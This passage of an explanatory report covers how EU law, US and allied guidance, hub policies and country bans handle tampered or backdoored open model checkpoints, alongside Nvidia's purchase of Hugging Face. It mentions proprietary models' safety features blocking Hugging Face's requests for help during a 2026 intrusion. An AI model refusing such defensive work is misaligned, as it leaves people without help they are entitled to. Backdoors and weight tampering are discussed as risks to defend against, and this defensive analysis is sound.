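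The best division of responsibility gives each party the checks that it can do most easily or that nobody else can do. The publisher would sign and keep records, the repackager would document its conversion, the hub would protect names and scan files, and the developer would verify, restrict and test the final application. The danger is that each party assumes another has checked. For example, neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio took responsibility for the chat-template weakness. A rule therefore has to specify which party does which check.

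### What the EU's AI Act asks of publishers

The AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, normally the organisation that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build the model into their products, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, although providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

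The information meant for other companies would be the most useful to an application developer. It covers the model's technical specifications and where its training data came from. But the provider of an open model doesn't have to supply it if the licence is free and open, the provider makes no money from the model, and the weights, architecture and instructions for use are public. Such a provider also doesn't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or appoint a representative, but still needs the copyright policy and the training summary.

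The exemption exists because open models are considered already transparent. That is reasonable for a model's architecture, which anyone can read from the files, but not for tampering, because public weights don't reveal a backdoor. The exemption also removes the document most likely to explain how the publisher made the weights.

No exemption covers models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers must test these models against adversarial attacks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. These duties are the closest the Act comes to requiring providers to ensure a model's integrity, but they apply only to the largest models.

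Many smaller models may escape the rules altogether. The Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model is 10²³ operations. A common estimate of training computation is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 7 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²² floating-point operations, just under the threshold. A model with 406 million weights, the median among downloads in 2025, would need about 41 trillion tokens to reach it. A model below the threshold can still qualify if it handles a wide enough range of tasks.

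### Modifiers, hosts and developers who change nothing

In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) explained who counts as the provider when several parties handle a model. If one company uploads its model to another company's repository, the uploader is the provider, not the host. Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training computation.

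For a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, reaching the threshold would take further training on roughly 670 billion. Few fine-tunes use nearly that much. Even the full post-training of the 4-billion-weight agent described earlier took only about 6% as much processor time as its pretraining. Quantisation involves little or no training, so a repackager normally stays below the threshold too. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computation the original model's training used, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk.

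The threshold is a reasonable measure of new capability, but it has almost nothing to do with tampering, which can take very little computation. There is still a case for the Commission's choice, because a low threshold would burden thousands of honest hobbyists and criminals would not file the documents at any threshold. Those who cross it have to document only their own changes.

A developer who runs an open checkpoint unchanged is generally not its provider, and so has no duty under the EU's model rules to investigate its origin. However, if the publisher has clearly excluded the EU market, a company that builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU becomes the model's provider, and would have to document a training process it never saw.

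The developer may also have duties as the provider of an AI system. These depend on how the system is used and are much stricter for high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be protected against attacks, including, where appropriate, the poisoning of training data and pretrained components. A developer of an ordinary chatbot has no equivalent duty under the Act.

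The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so companies have good reason to follow them.

### When the Cyber Resilience Act applies

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a regulation on the security of digital products, comes closer to an explicit duty to check. Under Article 13(5), manufacturers must exercise due diligence when they integrate third-party components, including free and open-source ones, to make sure these don't compromise the product's security. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

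Whether the Act covers an application depends on how the user gets it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the Commission's final guidance, an app installed on a phone is a product, but a web application is not. A company could therefore offer the same chatbot, with the same checkpoint, as both a phone app and a web application, and have a duty of due diligence only for the phone app.

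Phone apps often send questions to a model on a server. The European Commission's March 2026 draft of the guidance treated server software as part of the product if the manufacturer developed it and the product needs it for one of its functions. It treated a ready-made service from another company much like a third-party component, which the manufacturer still has to assess. An app maker therefore probably can't avoid the duty by moving an inherited checkpoint from the phone to a server.

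The Act lists four actions that due diligence may include, and a manufacturer should consider one or more of them. They suit ordinary software better than checkpoints:

| Action | What it could show about a free checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Check that the component's maker has shown compliance, for example by a CE mark | Usually nothing, because a free component outside commercial supply doesn't need the mark |
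| Check its history of security updates | Little, because publishers seldom repair released weights |
| Search public databases of vulnerabilities | Problems that someone has already found and reported |
| Carry out further security tests | Some malicious files and backdoors, within the limits of current tests |

A manufacturer could take all four actions and still miss a backdoor in the weights. The list also omits signatures and hashes, which would take little effort and would catch many altered copies.

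It is unclear whether weights count as a component, because the Act defines software as computer code and weights are numbers. Chat templates and Python files are much easier to classify as code. The question may matter less than it seems, since the manufacturer has to assess the security of the whole product, including the model.

Other parties have far lighter duties. Someone who gives software away without monetising it is generally not supplying it commercially, and hosting files in an open repository doesn't by itself make a hub a distributor. The Act also gives lighter duties to stewards, its term for organisations that provide sustained support for free software intended for commercial use. For a free checkpoint in a commercial app, the EU's rules therefore leave most of the duty to check with the app's manufacturer, which knows the least about how the checkpoint was trained.

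Two provisions of the Act could correct this imbalance. The first allows the Commission to set up voluntary security attestations for free components, which the companies or public bodies that use them could pay for. A hundred manufacturers could then share the cost of one thorough assessment. The second allows authorities to request bills of materials and combine them to study the EU's dependence on particular components. If those lists named models, officials could estimate how many products derive from the same checkpoint, a figure nobody has now.

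Part of the Act already applies. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and serious incidents within 24 hours, even for products sold earlier (Jones Day, 2026). A manufacturer who learned that attackers were using a backdoor in its app's model would probably have to report it. A manufacturer who finds a flaw in a component must also tell whoever maintains it and deal with the flaw in its own product. A flaw in a model is harder to deal with than one in a library, because the repair may require a different checkpoint.

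Liability gives companies another reason to check. A separate EU directive makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by unsafe products even if they weren't at fault, and it covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person would still have to connect the damage to a defect, which could be very difficult if a backdoor left no trace.

### Guidance and procurement in the US and allied countries

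The US and its allies have published more specific advice than the EU, but most of it is voluntary. In April 2024 the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand advised organisations to confirm the origin and integrity of AI components with signatures and checksums, and to inspect imported models in a separate, secure environment before using them. The US standards agency, NIST, gave similar advice that July, covering adapters and configuration settings as well as models.

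Under Britain's voluntary code of practice on AI security, from January 2025, developers should publish hashes of the model components they release, and an organisation that uses a poorly documented model should be able to justify the choice in writing. Written justification is a sensible duty for a company that reuses checkpoints, because it takes little effort and makes somebody decide whether the risk is worthwhile.

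Purchasing rules can turn such advice into an obligation for suppliers. The US defence authorisation act of December 2025 ordered the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it buys, addressing risks such as data poisoning and tampering, and to include it in contracts. The framework binds suppliers once its terms are in their contracts. Civilian agencies, by contrast, no longer have to collect a standard security attestation from software suppliers, because the White House budget office withdrew that requirement in January 2026. They may still ask for one, or for a bill of materials.

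Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, member states must consider the Act's security requirements when they buy products it covers. Neither that provision nor the American budget office's policy requires a signed model or a record of the models it was derived from. A government department could require both in its contracts, and demand from a large buyer might persuade more publishers to sign their models than advice would.

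### What hubs promise, and the sale of Hugging Face

Hugging Face scans for malware and unsafe pickle files, but these scans don't guarantee that a model behaves as described.

Hugging Face's content policy mostly concerns models that help their users attack others, rather than tampered checkpoints that harm the people who use them. Stokel-Walker reports that it prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026 the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 advertised for offensive hacking, but similar models remained, including others from the same account, and the company didn't explain the difference. Developers should be cautious about assuming that a model complies with a hub's rules just because the hub still offers it.

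Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has not changed these practices so far. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive promised that the hub would stay open to every model builder and that users would not need Nvidia hardware. On security, Huang wrote only that Nvidia's resources "can help improve" safety and reliability, among other things. He made no commitment in the announcement on scanning, signatures or account names.

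As of 4 December 2026, Nvidia still expected to close its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026). The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, 2026). Regulators could attach conditions to the sale, though an antitrust inquiry is more likely to concern competition than tampering.

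Nvidia has far more money than Hugging Face and already signs models in its own catalogue, so as the new owner it could improve security by paying for more reviewers and making signing routine. But Nvidia has also published more than 500 models on the hub. After the sale, it would both sign those models and run the site that scans them, so a user who wanted an independent check on one would have to look elsewhere.

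### Restrictions based on the publisher's country

Some governments exclude publishers from particular countries instead of checking their models. In February 2025 Australia ordered its government bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from their systems. The US defence act of December 2025 requires the Defense Department to exclude AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent company, High-Flyer, but allows waivers for purposes such as research.

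Such restrictions deal with two risks. DeepSeek's own app sends users' conversations to the company's servers, where the Chinese government might obtain them. Running downloaded weights on a private machine removes that risk, but the model could still have hidden behaviour. A ban on the app may therefore be justified even if the weights are harmless.

The argument for using a model's origin as a proxy for its integrity is that testing has limits. A government can put pressure on companies in its territory, and a foreign customer would have little chance of obtaining their training records or suing them. A clean public record is also weak evidence against a backdoor planted by a state. A defence ministry has other models to choose from and can reasonably decide that the risk isn't worth taking. The House Homeland Security Committee's report on Chinese models supports this caution, although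 it doesn't show that anyone planted a backdoor.

A model's country of origin is a much weaker guide to the attacks that have come to light. The impersonators of 2026 imitated both American and Chinese models, so a rule that allowed only American models would not have protected a developer who believed the fake Privacy Filter came from OpenAI. Poisoned web pages can also reach model developers in any country.

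A model's country of origin can also be hard to define. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has published versions of Meta's Llama that it trained on answers from its own R1 model. The same difficulty arises when an American company fine-tunes Qwen, a Chinese model. A ban that covered derivatives would also depend on publishers' declarations and lineage tests, neither of which is fully reliable.

Exclusion can also deprive defenders of useful tools. During the July 2026 intrusion, safety features in American proprietary models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help. The company contained the attack with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which it ran on its own machines.

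Restricting checkpoints by country therefore makes most sense for organisations that a foreign state has a strong reason to target and that can afford the alternatives. For an ordinary application, it is more useful to know that the file is the one its publisher released than to know that it came from an approved country.
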